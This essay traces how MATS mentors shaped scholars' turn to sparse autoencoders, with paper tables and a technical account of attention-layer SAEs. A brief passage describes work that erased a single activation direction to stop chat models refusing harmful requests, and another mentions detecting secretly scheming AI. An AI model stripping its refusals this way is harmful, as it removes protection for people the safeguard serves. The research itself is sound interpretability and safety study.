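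They may well cancel out on average, but not for each applicant. Someone whose taste resembled Sharkey's would gain from an original proposal, because it would show initiative and interest him, while someone with very different taste would lose. The rule could therefore still select people who thought as he did. An applicant who was unsure of Sharkey's taste could avoid the risk by picking an idea from the list, and seven of the nine would have led to SAEs, so applicants had good reason to propose SAEs even without being required to.

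Sharkey's other, more general criteria were scientific ability, relevant mathematics, engineering skill, other prerequisites for interpretability research, serious engagement with AI safety, and enough conscientiousness to bring a project to reasonable completion. He had deliberately chosen people with different strengths for his previous cohort and thought it had worked well. His account suggests that he influenced projects mostly before they began. Once a project was under way, he met scholars for an hour a week, mostly to hear how things were going, and offered "light steering if necessary and desired."

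A later version of Sharkey's statement, MATS's *Lee Sharkey*, repeats much of the earlier wording about safety and still gives better methods as the stream's main aim. Because of this reuse, a sentence that MATS published in 2024 may describe what Sharkey wanted in 2023.

### Conmy and Garriga-Alonso

Conmy mainly wanted projects that proposed original ways to scale up interpretability, or that showed that studying a model's internals helps with practical safety problems such as jailbreaks, flattery and hallucinations. He wrote that he was working with SAEs a lot but that scholars didn't have to. He preferred to discuss experiments rather than theory, and suggested that people who wanted to do theoretical research might be better off with another mentor.

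Conmy would probably have accepted a project without SAEs, but a scholar with ten weeks would have had practical reasons to choose them, since a mentor who uses a method every day can spot mistakes sooner and probably has code to share. His interests also weren't independent of Nanda's. Conmy had been a MATS scholar himself, and in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* Nanda praised a paper that Conmy had written with two others in his stream. The two now worked on the same team at Google DeepMind, so applicants had less of a choice between them than it might seem.

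Garriga-Alonso wanted his stream to study how neural networks learn to plan, so that researchers could detect an AI that was secretly scheming. Ideally, they could examine a network and either extract the objective it was pursuing or establish that it had none. His four example projects included looking for alternative plans inside a chess-playing network, studying how a network trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban settles on one plan over another, and building a test system for planning that was more like a language model.

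Only the fourth project involved SAEs, and it was about testing them. Garriga-Alonso wanted better ways to measure whether the features an SAE finds are valid, for example by checking whether simple descriptions fit the low-level features and whether simple combinations of those account for the features in the next layer. The project followed on from research his scholars did in 2024.

These ideas came too late to explain what his first scholars did in Winter 2023-24, but there is a little evidence about that cohort. In a testimonial for MATS, Garriga-Alonso wrote that mentoring had let him make progress on research ideas that he considered important but hadn't had time for, so at least some of that winter's ideas must have been his. One of his scholars also had interests of their own. In a blog post written a few days before the program started, *Starting up this blog again (MATS)* (2024),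 the scholar, who had been studying the field for several months, already had a list of areas to work on but noted that it might change.

| Mentor | Probable date | What he tested | Where projects came from | Place of SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda | Task and training: Winter 2023-24; criteria undated | About 10 hours of research, then a two-week sprint in pairs | Pairs continued their sprint projects; Nanda also had ideas to offer | Absent from his criteria; a lecture topic and the subject of one of four papers |
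| Sharkey | Late 2023 | A written proposal, plus scientific, mathematical and engineering ability | The applicant, with or without his list | Named in six of nine ideas |
| Conmy | 2024 | No test described | Preferred original proposals within his interests | A method he used a lot but didn't require |
| Garriga-Alonso | Late 2024 or after | No test described | Offered examples | Subject of one of four ideas |

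Judging by these statements, only Sharkey openly steered applicants towards SAEs in late 2023, and he left them free to work on other topics. Nanda, who had far more scholars than most mentors, mentioned SAEs only in his teaching.

Other interpretability mentors had different interests. Erik Jenner, Stephen Casper and Jessica Rumbelow, who all joined MATS in Winter 2023-24, described their plans in MATS's *Concept-Based Interpretability*, and none of them mentioned SAEs. Jenner was interested in detecting when a model reaches its answer in an unusual way, Casper in editing or removing what a model knows, and Rumbelow in generating inputs that reveal a model's concepts without using its training data. An applicant could have spent that winter on interpretability without using SAEs, so the method's popularity in some streams wasn't just a result of what the whole field was doing.

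Casper also asked for a project proposal, on one of his three topics or something similar, but he told applicants that it didn't commit them to the project. He used it to see how they thought. Sharkey may have used the proposals he received at least partly for the same purpose. A scholar admitted with a proposal about SAEs didn't necessarily carry it out, and one who proposed something else may have ended up with an idea from Sharkey's list.

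### How mentors judged the applications

A mentor's published criteria are a poor guide to how they scored applicants. Sharkey warned that his list was "not a score sheet." Nanda said that he gave enthusiasm little weight, but he didn't rank his other criteria. Conmy and Garriga-Alonso published no criteria beyond their research interests. Even a mentor who tried to follow a list would have had to decide, for example, whether a clever experiment made up for careless reasoning.

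MATS told applicants for Winter 2023-24 that mentors would judge them mainly on their answers to the selection questions and their relevant research experience. Experience may have counted for more than the answers. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes an applicant who answered written questions for 13 mentors in Summer 2024, only three of whom offered an interview. Most of the applicant's twelve interview invitations came from other mentors, including one who later made an offer even though the applicant had skipped that mentor's questions for lack of time.

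One unusually successful applicant found that mentors cared most in interviews about research experience close to their own interests. Several wanted to brainstorm project ideas, which the applicant regretted not having practiced more. Some mentors' current interests had little to do with their earlier papers, so an applicant who had studied those papers could still misjudge what the mentor wanted. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that an applicant's project ideas could matter a good deal in interviews that left no public record.

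In a comment quoted in *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, Nanda explained that he held no interviews, relied heavily on the work task and gave weight to quite different things from other mentors. The research write-ups he accepted and rejected would show whether applicants who chose SAEs did better than equally able applicants who chose circuits, but he didn't publish them as a set.

The most systematic evidence on selection at MATS is *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, part of the program's 2026 analysis of its own selection data. It uses a statistical model to estimate which attributes made a group of streams more likely to rank an applicant. It excludes Nanda because he ran a separate selection process, and Garriga-Alonso, whose stream had dropped out by then. Nanda is the only one of the four mentors who wrote that shared taste counted in admission, and there are still no figures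 on how much it did.

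## What scholars reported and what they worked on

In a survey of the Summer 2023 MATS cohort, which had 60 scholars, about a quarter of respondents reported "total creative control" over their research direction. Another quarter picked a project from a list or took one that their mentor assigned, and the remaining half fell somewhere in between.

The following winter, the most common arrangement was again a middle one, in which mentors shaped the research. MATS described the arrangements differently for the two cohorts, so it's hard to tell whether scholars had more or less freedom that winter.

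### What the survey answers could hide

Scholars in the middle group had very different relationships with their mentors. One winter scholar's mentor helped set an ambitious research agenda and encouraged the team to drive it forward and add its own ideas. Another scholar found the mentor's advice about research directions helpful and thought they would have done far less valuable work alone. A third, whose mentor knew only the outline of the project, called the distance "great for intellectual freedom and exploration" but would have liked the mentor to be more involved.

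Mentors spent a median of two hours a week communicating with each winter scholar, and an average of three. The median comes to about 20 of the 400 hours in ten weeks of full-time work, so scholars must have made most everyday decisions on their own. But a mentor can settle a topic in one conversation. In Summer 2023, about half of scholars had mentors who discussed only the broad outlines of projects, and MATS found no correlation between a mentor's attention to detail and time spent with scholars.

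Mentors had some reason to leave the choice to scholars. In Summer 2023 they rated their scholars' research taste at 7.1 out of 10 on average, where a 7 meant the scholar could typically find and pursue fruitful directions independently. But mentors gave these ratings after they had begun working with the scholars, so the ratings may partly reflect what the mentors had taught.

Far fewer mentors than expected said that MATS had advanced their research agenda, but progress on their particular projects was among the four most common benefits they reported. One mentor wrote that a project on benchmarking interpretability was getting done that otherwise wouldn't have been. This was probably InterpBench, a set of networks with known circuits for testing interpretability methods. Garriga-Alonso wrote the paper with two scholars and another researcher. If he was the mentor, he wanted the project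 to happen, so he probably suggested it.

These answers are self-reports, and people often misjudge where their ideas come from. A scholar may remember choosing a topic but forget the remark that prompted it. Mentors also endorsed scholars for the extension phase, and MATS noted that this could make scholars reluctant to tell mentors about problems. Scholars may have been more candid in a survey, but one who wanted to stay on had little reason to complain about a mentor who controlled too much or too little.

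MATS also didn't break down the results by stream, so the survey is of little use for working out how projects started in Nanda's. He had about nine scholars in Summer 2023, and all of them could have been among the 15 or so with total control, or among the 15 who picked from a list or took an assignment.

The most serious gap in the surveys is that they covered control over the research direction but not earlier influences on the choice of direction, such as Nanda's lectures on SAEs. A better survey would have recorded what scholars planned to study when they applied, after the training phase, and at the end of the program.

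MATS asked scholars what they would have done without the program. In Winter 2023-24, 24% said they would most likely have done alignment research on their own, and 13% with a mentor. One expected to do "similar research but more independently." For such scholars, MATS may have changed the quality of the work more than its subject. But alignment is a broad field, and these scholars might still have picked different topics without MATS.

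### Interpretability's share of the research

The subjects scholars presented are easier to establish than their reasons for choosing them. About a fifth of the final projects in Summer 2023 involved mechanistic interpretability, and about a third involved evaluations or demonstrations of what models can do. In Winter 2023-24, mechanistic interpretability featured in 37% of scholars' talks. Interpretability of all kinds accounted for 44% of scholar research but featured in 52% of the talks, enough to fill the first day of the two-day symposium.

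The closest comparison is between 20% and 37%, since both describe mechanistic work that scholars presented at the end of the program. It suggests that this branch of interpretability nearly doubled its share in half a year. This is somewhat uncertain, because not every scholar's work appeared at the Summer 2023 symposium and some projects fell into more than one category. The 52% figure covers all of interpretability, so it is not comparable with the 20% for mechanistic work alone.

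The 52% and the 44% describe the same cohort but count different things. Two scholars can share a talk, and one scholar can contribute to several projects. If 28 of 63 scholars worked on interpretability in pairs, with one talk per pair, and everyone else gave a talk alone, interpretability would account for 14 of 49 talks, or 29%, even though 44% of scholars worked on it.

The actual difference went the other way, so joint talks can't explain it. A more likely reason is that a talk could "feature" interpretability without being mainly about it. A scholar who used interpretability tools to remove dangerous knowledge from a model might count towards interpretability in the talks but towards another field in the division of research. The 44% is the better figure for judging how many people a mentor could have influenced.

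### How much of it took place in Nanda's stream

Nanda supervised ten of the 63 scholars in the Winter 2023-24 cohort, or 16%. The other 22 mentors supervised the remaining 53, an average of 2.4 each. Interpretability's 44% share is about 28 scholars. If all ten of Nanda's scholars are among them, he supervised about 36% of the program's interpretability scholars.

Nanda's share of the mechanistic interpretability scholars was probably higher. If every mechanistic talk also counted as an interpretability talk, 71% of the interpretability talks (37 of 52) were mechanistic. The same proportion of the 28 scholars would be about 20 people, and Nanda's ten would be half of them. This is a rough estimate because it applies a proportion of talks to a number of people.

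If Nanda's lectures persuaded five scholars to try SAEs, they would influence 18% of the interpretability scholars, while a mentor who assigned a topic to both of their two scholars would influence only 7%.

Mechanistic interpretability grew from a fifth of presentations in Summer 2023 to 37% the following winter, while the share of scholars in Nanda's stream barely changed, from about 15% to 16%. Most of the growth probably came from other streams, including Garriga-Alonso's, which was new that winter.

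### The papers

None of these figures separates SAEs from the rest of interpretability. The papers do, but they give an incomplete picture. MATS's *Summer 2023* lists papers from that cohort and the scholars who worked on them, and *Winter 2024* does the same for the Winter 2023-24 cohort. The table below includes only part of MATS's list for Summer 2024.

A paper counts as interpretability here if its abstract is mainly about what happens inside a neural network, or about a tool for studying that. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are central to a paper if its main result depends on training, testing or using them. Transcoders count as SAEs because they use the same kind of sparse dictionary. The count excludes *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which is a review, and gradient routing, which is a way of training a network to keep different abilities in different parts of the network.

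MATS names the scholars on each paper but not their mentors, so the table lists each paper's last author, who in this field is usually the supervisor.

| Paper | Cohort | Last author | SAEs central? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* | Summer 2023 | Nanda | No |
| *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* | Summer 2023 | Nanda | No |
| *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* | Summer 2023 | Nanda | No |
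| *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* | Summer 2023 | Nanda | No |
| *Copy Suppression* | Summer 2023 | Nanda | No |
| *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* | Summer 2023 | Sharkey | Yes |
| *Representation Engineering* | Summer 2023 | Dan Hendrycks | No |
| *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* | Winter 2023-24 | Nanda | Yes |
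| *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* | Winter 2023-24 | Nanda | Yes (transcoders) |
| *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* | Winter 2023-24 | Sharkey | Yes |
| *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* | Winter 2023-24 | Garriga-Alonso | No |
| *InterpBench* | Winter 2023-24 | Garriga-Alonso | No |
| *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* | Winter 2023-24 | Garriga-Alonso | No |
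| *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* | Winter 2023-24 | Lawrence Chan | No |
| *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* | Winter 2023-24 | Marius Hobbhahn | No |
| *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* | Winter 2023-24 | Paul Riechers (scholar) | No |
| *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* | Summer 2024 | Nanda | Yes |
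| *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* | Summer 2024 | Nanda | Yes |
| *Do I Know This Entity?* | Summer 2024 | Nanda | Yes |
| *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* | Summer 2024 (uncertain) | Nanda | No |
| *Interpretability as Compression* | Summer 2024 | Sharkey | Yes |
| *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* | Summer 2024 | Sharkey | No |
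| *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* | Summer 2024 | Conmy | Yes |
| *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* | Summer 2024 | Garriga-Alonso | No |
| *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* | Summer 2024 | Samuel Marks | Yes |
| *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* | Summer 2024 | Christian Schroeder de Witt | Yes |
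| *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* | Summer 2024 | Kola Ayonrinde (scholar, sole author) | Yes |
| *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* | Summer 2024 | Jason Gross | No |
| *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* | Summer 2024 | Adam Shai | No |

Grouped by last author, the number of SAE papers out of all interpretability papers is:

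| Last author | Summer 2023 | Winter 2023-24 | Summer 2024 | Total | Share of the 29 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 5 of 11 | 38% |
| Sharkey | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 14% |
| Garriga-Alonso | – | 0 of 3 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 4 | 14% |
| Conmy | – | – | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 3% |
| Others | 0 of 1 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 9 | 31% |
| All | 1 of 7 | 3 of 9 | 8 of 13 | 12 of 29 | 100% |

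Nanda's papers changed the most. His Summer 2023 scholars studied an attention head that stops a model from repeating itself, how models compensate when a researcher disables a component, and the direction that represents positive or negative sentiment. None of their five papers centered on SAEs, but five of the next six did. The change came after *Towards Monosemanticity* and after Nanda lectured on SAEs in his training phase, so the papers don't show how much of it was due to his teaching and how much to the new method's popularity. That popularity didn't draw in every stream, since Garriga-Alonso's three interpretability papers from the same winter were all about circuits.

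Sharkey's scholars were working on SAEs before the method became popular. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by the scholar Hoagy Cunningham with Sharkey and three others, came out on 15 September 2023, according to MATS. That was nine months after Sharkey and two colleagues proposed the method and shortly before *Towards Monosemanticity* came out. Cunningham's paper is the only one about SAEs among the seven from Summer 2023.

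### How far to trust the count

MATS says its main research page "highlights" projects, so its lists may favor successful papers. The lists also leave out blog posts, which are a large part of what scholars publish. In a MATS survey of 72 alumni of its first four programs, LessWrong posts were the most common kind of publication, and 45% of respondents had written one. Unpublished research is missing too, and according to a later MATS survey, about a quarter of the scholars in the extension phase after Winter 2023-24 hadn't published results in any form.

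Nanda's stream had ten scholars that winter. The two papers with him as last author list five MATS scholars in total, and some of those may not have been his, so at least half of his stream is missing from them. Both papers center on SAEs or transcoders, but the missing scholars could have worked on something else.

Two of them may have written the paper on refusal. MATS lists it under Summer 2024, with Aaquib Syed and Andy Arditi as its scholars. Nanda is the last author, so he was probably their mentor. The cohort is doubtful, because Oscar Obeso co-wrote both this paper and *Do I Know This Entity?*, but MATS lists him as a scholar only on the second. That would make sense if the work on refusal began in an earlier cohort, before he joined. If the paper belongs to Winter 2023-24, SAEs were central to two of Nanda's three papers that winter and to all three the following summer.

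"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" shows that Nanda's scholars could do prominent work without SAEs. They compared chat models' activations on harmful and harmless requests and found a single direction that controls refusal. Erasing it stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This worked in 13 models with up to 72 billion parameters.

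Last authorship can also mislead about who supervised a paper. Riechers was himself the scholar on the belief-state paper, and neither Chan nor Hobbhahn was a MATS mentor that winter. The attention-layer paper by Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues counts for Nanda, but Conmy was also an author. Karvonen was in Nanda's stream, but his paper on board games counts for Marks because Nanda wasn't an author. The table is therefore better at showing that a few mentors were involved in much of the work than at ranking them.

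### Signs of where the ideas came from

Author lists can show whether a scholar led a project or joined one. All eleven of Nanda's papers have a MATS scholar as first author, as do three of Sharkey's four and three of Garriga-Alonso's four. First authors usually do most of the work, so Nanda's scholars were more than assistants on his projects. But a scholar can lead a project that was the mentor's idea.

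The exceptions seem to be projects that scholars joined. Dan Braun, who had proposed SAEs with Sharkey in 2022, was first author of the paper on end-to-end SAEs, and Jordan Taylor was the only MATS scholar among its four authors. The paper on Sokoban, a puzzle that Garriga-Alonso later used as an example in his advice to applicants, had seven authors, of whom only Maximilian Li was a MATS scholar. In both cases, the idea probably came from the mentor or his colleagues.

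A few papers also match ideas that mentors had already published. Two of Sharkey's Summer 2024 scholars, Michael Pearce and Alice Rigg, co-wrote a paper on interpreting bilinear layers, a subject on his list for applicants. They departed from his suggestion by working directly from the layers' weights instead of making SAEs central.

Nanda's scholars published papers on two questions he had in mind for them in late 2023: why models refuse requests and why they make things up. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, which addresses the second question, Javier Ferrando and Obeso used SAEs to find directions that indicate whether a model recognizes a person or a film. By changing these directions, they could make a model invent facts about something it didn't know, or decline to answer questions about something it did.

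Both questions were obvious to safety researchers, so the scholars could have thought of them independently, but it would be a considerable coincidence if they had arrived at two of his few examples without him. Even if he suggested the questions, he may not have chosen the methods. The scholars used SAEs for one and a simpler technique for the other.

Other papers suggest that scholars could follow their own interests far from their mentor's specialty. In Winter 2023-24, Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas wrote a paper with Garriga-Alonso on how training a model with human feedback can fail when the measure of success has rare but extreme errors. It was mostly mathematical and had nothing to do with interpretability. Ayonrinde stayed closer to his mentor's field. He wrote one SAE paper with Pearce and Sharkey and another alone. The second, which proposed two new ways to choose which latents an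 SAE uses, was probably his own idea.

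## Tracing the papers on attention-layer sparse autoencoders

Some teams state publicly who thought of their project, including one in Nanda's stream that worked on SAEs for attention layers. Connor Kissane and Robert Krzyzanowski began this project in December 2023, while they were still competing for places in Berkeley, and finished it with a paper six months later.

Kissane and Krzyzanowski described their two-week sprint in *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs*, a post they wrote with Conmy and Nanda and published on 16 January 2024, just over a week into the research phase. The same four people published two more posts, on 3 February and 6 March, before the phase ended. In June, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues brought the results together in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), and Conmy collected the posts, by then four, in a series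 titled *Attention Output SAEs*.

The paper's fifth author, Joseph Bloom, was a scholar in the same cohort and later became a supervisor. In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024), he named Nanda and Conmy as his mentors, so Conmy was evidently helping to run the stream that winter even though MATS didn't list him as a mentor.

### What an attention layer computes

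A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Towards Monosemanticity* studied neurons from an MLP layer, which processes each token separately. In an attention layer, several heads run in parallel, each moving information from earlier tokens to later ones. GPT-2 Small, a model with about 100 million parameters, has 12 attention layers with 12 heads each.

For every token, each head computes a query, a key and a value, all of them short lists of numbers. The dot product of the current token's query with an earlier token's key gives a score, and the head converts its scores into weights that add up to one. If A(t, s) is the weight that head j gives to token s when the model is processing token t, and v(s) is the value at s, the head's result is

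zⱼ(t) = the sum over s of A(t, s) · v(s)

Queries and keys determine which tokens a head takes information from, and values determine what that information is. The layer joins the results of all its heads into one long list, z = (z₁, z₂, …, z_H), and multiplies it by a matrix to produce its output.

Kissane and Krzyzanowski trained their SAE on z, one step before the attention layer's final output, which is the more obvious place for one. They expected to find the same features in both places, because only a linear map separates them. But this map mixes the heads together, while in z each head has its own block of numbers. In GPT-2 Small, z has 768 numbers, 64 from each head. They used one SAE for all of z, instead of one per head, in case the model spreads some features over several heads.

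An SAE trained on z rebuilds it from the columns of the decoder matrix D. Each column d is as long as z, so researchers can cut it into the same blocks, d₁ to d_H, and compare their lengths. The share of a latent that belongs to head k is

share of head k = ‖dₖ‖ / (‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖ + … + ‖d_H‖)

Suppose a layer has two heads and a latent's column has blocks of length 0.6 and 0.8. The whole column has length one, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and the heads' shares are 0.6/1.4 = 43% and 0.8/1.4 = 57%. Real latents can be much more spread out. One of the team's GPT-2 Small latents on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, has 18% and 16% as its two largest shares. If all 12 heads contributed equally, each would have about 8%.

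These shares are the same whatever the text, so they are only a rough guide to what a head does. For particular texts, the team used a method they called direct feature attribution. Before the ReLU, a latent's activation is the dot product of its row e in the encoder matrix with z, plus a constant. That dot product is a sum with one term per head:

e · z = e₁ · z₁ + e₂ · z₂ + … + e_H · z_H

Each zⱼ is a sum over tokens, so splitting each head's term again shows which words activated the latent. A reader of the first post objected that ReLU isn't linear. The authors replied that it leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the split is valid whenever the latent is active. A more serious limitation is that the method takes the attention weights as given, so it can show that a head drew on the word "dog" but not why the head gave that word so much weight.

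### From two layers to two billion parameters

The sprint model, GELU-2L, had only two layers. Kissane and Krzyzanowski trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on its second attention layer, overnight on a single graphics card. On average, about 12 latents were active per token. They examined 50 latents, found that 38 (76%) ever fired, and judged about 31 of those 38 (82%) to be interpretable.

They tested how much the SAE's copy of z left out by substituting the copy for the original and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. They compared this with zero ablation, which replaces z with zeros. If a model's loss rises from 3.0 to 4.0 with zeros but only to 3.2 with the copy, the SAE has recovered 80% of the loss. Their SAE recovered 87%.

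Percentages like this can overstate how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations, because they are measured against the crude baseline of replacing the activations with zeros. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), Nanda replaced an MLP layer's activations with their average and recovered 25% of the loss, even though an average contains no information about the text in question.

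By early February the team had trained SAEs for every attention layer of GPT-2 Small. Bloom later trained one for a single layer of Gemma-2B, a Google model with two billion parameters. Kissane and colleagues report these results:

| Model | Attention layers studied | Average active latents | Loss recovered | Latents judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-2L | 1 of 2 | 12 | 87% | 83% |
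| GPT-2 Small | All 12 | 3 to 21, depending on the layer | 76% to 99% | 60% to 97%, average 80% |
| Gemma-2B | 1 | 90 | 75% | 66% |

In GPT-2 Small, ten of the 12 SAEs recovered more than 80% of the loss, and eight had fewer than 20 active latents on average. The Gemma SAE was worse on every measure. This may mean that the method gets harder on bigger models, but one layer is too little evidence to tell. The interpretability figures are also rough. The researchers judged 30 latents per layer by eye, so the gap between 83% and 66% amounts to five latents. They did most of their research on GPT-2 Small and learned little about Gemma except that the method worked there.

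### What the latents responded to

Three families of latents turned up in all the models.

Induction latents respond to repetition. If a text contains "blackboard" and then "black" again, one latent fires on the second "black" and makes the model more likely to predict "board." A single head accounted for 94% of the variation in this latent's activation. Kissane and Krzyzanowski then found 586 other latents for which the same head's share was at least 60%. In a simple test, 450 of them behaved like induction latents, compared with three of 500 latents that had little to do with the head. They worried that if the model has one such feature for every token it could predict, an SAE would need about 50,000 latents for this family alone, and that a few more such families could make training very expensive.

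Local-context latents are active for a short stretch of text that has a clear end. One fires in questions that begin with "Which." Several heads contributed to it. The two ways of dividing a latent among heads gave different results for one of those heads, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

Latents that represent high-level context can stay active for almost a whole passage. One fires in texts about pets, and a single attention head can produce most of that latent's activation by attending to earlier words such as "dog" and "canine."

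All of these latents depend on information from earlier in the text, as researchers would expect from an attention layer. The families are reassuring evidence that the SAEs found something real, but they didn't change researchers' understanding of what attention does. The team's later work on individual heads was more informative. For each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small, Krzyzanowski inspected the ten latents to which it contributed the largest share. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads, so the team estimated that about 90% of the heads do more than one job.

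That estimate depends on a small sample of latents and one person's judgment of which ones belong together. But the team confirmed one case without using SAEs. The latents suggested that one head both copied digits and completed web addresses. When the researchers disabled the heads in its layer one at a time, disabling this one hurt performance on both tasks the most.

Kissane used the same approach to study why models have several induction heads that seem to do the same thing. He compared two in the same layer of GPT-2 Small. One mostly acted when at least two tokens in a row matched the earlier text, and the other needed only one. He checked this by changing a token so that only one still matched. On average, the first head's share of attention to the expected token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the other head still gave it 0.43.

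### The word "and"

The team's best evidence that SAEs were useful came from indirect object identification, the task from Nanda's reading group. In this task, a model must end a sentence about Mary and John with "Mary," the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues, who wrote the original study, had found that some heads detect the repeated name and send later heads a signal about its position, which helps the model avoid that name. They couldn't work out what the signal consisted of and called this one of the most interesting questions for future research.

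Kissane took the SAE for a layer that produces part of this signal and removed its latents one at a time. Removing any of three latents noticeably changed how strongly the model favored "Mary" over "John." All three fired on a repeated name, but which of them fired depended on whether the name had first appeared before or after "and." He concluded that the model was tracking which side of "and" the name had been on, and that the signal might have nothing to do with counting positions.

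He tested this idea without SAEs by replacing the signal with the one the model produced for a different sentence. In one version, he changed the names, added text at the beginning and put more words between the two mentions of the repeated name, but kept that name on the same side of "and." The model retained 93% of its preference for the right answer, relative to zero ablation. In another version, he changed only "and" to "alongside," and the model retained 43%.

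Because the test didn't use the SAE, its result can't have been an artifact of the SAE's training. Ge and colleagues also found latents related to "and" in the same task, and the team thanks Keith Wynroe in the paper for related, independent observations. The team couldn't study the whole circuit with SAEs because those for several other layers distorted the model's behavior on the task too much.

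### Later research on attention

Researchers applied the method to at least one model larger than Google's Gemma. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used an early draft of the paper to train SAEs on the attention outputs of models with up to seven billion parameters, and published their results first.

The SAEs left open the large question of how a head computes its attention weights. Anthropic later tried to make both halves of the process easier to understand. In 2025, its researchers described an attempt to replace whole attention layers with layers that had more, simpler heads in *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the company's online journal. Some of the new heads had clear functions, including what looked like induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. The researchers thought the most likely reason was that they hadn't trained the replacement layers well, which was hard to fix because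 the design had so many parts.

In 2026 Anthropic introduced HeadVis in the same journal, as a tool for finding and examining interesting attention heads. Anthropic's researchers used it to study "fuzzy" induction, in which a head continues a pattern without an exact match in the earlier text. They explained it as ordinary induction on features instead of tokens. Kissane and Krzyzanowski had seen such cases in their sprint, when their "board" latent fired on near-repetitions that their test for exact repetition missed. HeadVis starts with heads and uses features to explain them, so heads remain a useful unit of study even though most of them probably serve several functions.

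### Two projects on keys and queries

At least two other MATS projects applied the same family of methods to attention. *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads* also came out of a two-week sprint. Its author gives no date but describes SAEs as a proven tool only for MLP layers, which suggests the work was done before or alongside Kissane and Krzyzanowski's. Since only Nanda kept a training phase that winter, the author probably took part in it with them.

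This trainee studied queries and keys instead of outputs. In an induction head of a small two-layer model, most query latents meant something like "the current token is X," and most key latents meant something like "the previous token was X." Together they explain how induction works, because a token's query matches the key of the token that followed an earlier occurrence of it.

The trainee tested this on "Mr and Mrs Dursley were perfectly normal. Mr D." The model splits "Dursley" into "D," "urs" and "ley," and gave "urs" a probability of 0.89 as the next token. When the SAEs' copies replaced the original queries and keys, the probability was 0.88. Removing the key latent for "I follow D" lowered it to 0.008, while with that latent alone it was 0.78. Around a hundred latents were typically active in this head, but nearly all of them could be removed in this example without much effect.

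GPT-2 Small was harder because often about 85% of the latents never fired, and the trainee found this difficult to avoid without making hundreds of them active at once. The trainee also took a first look at two of the model's induction heads, found no obvious difference between them, and recommended studying them further. Kissane later made progress on a similar question by looking at outputs.

The other project came from Sharkey's stream in the same cohort. *Decomposing the QK Circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* argues that ordinary SAEs are a poor fit for queries and keys because they can describe each separately but don't show which query features respond to which key features. They also waste latents on differences that have no effect on the attention weights, since a head gives almost no weight to tokens with low scores, whatever the exact score. The Dursley example fits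 the second problem because so few of the active latents mattered.

Sharkey's stream therefore trained a pair of dictionaries to reproduce the attention weights instead of the queries and keys. With 2,400 latents in each dictionary and 12 heads, a layer of GPT-2 Small has about 69 million possible combinations of a query latent, a key latent and a head. The researchers could discard more than 99.9% of these combinations and still reproduce the attention weights accurately. That left 25,000 to 51,000 combinations per layer, still far too many for a person to read, and many of the latents they examined were opaque.

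### Where the idea came from

Kissane and Krzyzanowski's first post and the final paper both credit Nanda with suggesting the original project idea. This is much better evidence than an author list. Nanda co-signed the first statement, which appeared within weeks of the sprint, while everyone could still remember how the project had started. Kissane and Krzyzanowski had already got into the research phase when they published it, so they had less reason to be generous to their supervisor than scholars still awaiting a decision on their future. The statement also lists the suggestion separately from the guidance that Nanda and Conmy gave throughout.

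The technical details fit this account. In his replication of Anthropic's paper, Nanda had trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on two billion tokens, in batches of 4,096, using one A6000 graphics card. Kissane and Krzyzanowski used the same four settings. Nanda had also trained an SAE on an MLP layer of GELU-2L, which they used to trace one of their latents back to the layer before. Their sprint followed naturally from research that Nanda had been doing himself that autumn. The matching settings don't prove that he chose them for the pair, because his code was public and the trainee who studied queries and keys used some of it too.

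Anthropic's paper clearly made all three projects possible. Kissane and Krzyzanowski called theirs a replication of it on attention outputs, and the trainee who worked on queries and keys followed its training method. But a reader of the paper wouldn't necessarily have thought to study attention next. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, recalled that a year earlier he would have considered superposition in attention layers a minor problem compared with others in the field.

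Nanda also wasn't the first to think of using SAEs on attention layers. Logan Riggs, who co-authored Cunningham's SAE paper with Sharkey, wrote in *Sparse Autoencoders: Future Work* that his team had already trained dictionaries on attention outputs and that the dictionaries seemed quite interpretable. A commenter discussing the team's plans recommended training on z, for the same two reasons that Kissane and Krzyzanowski gave.

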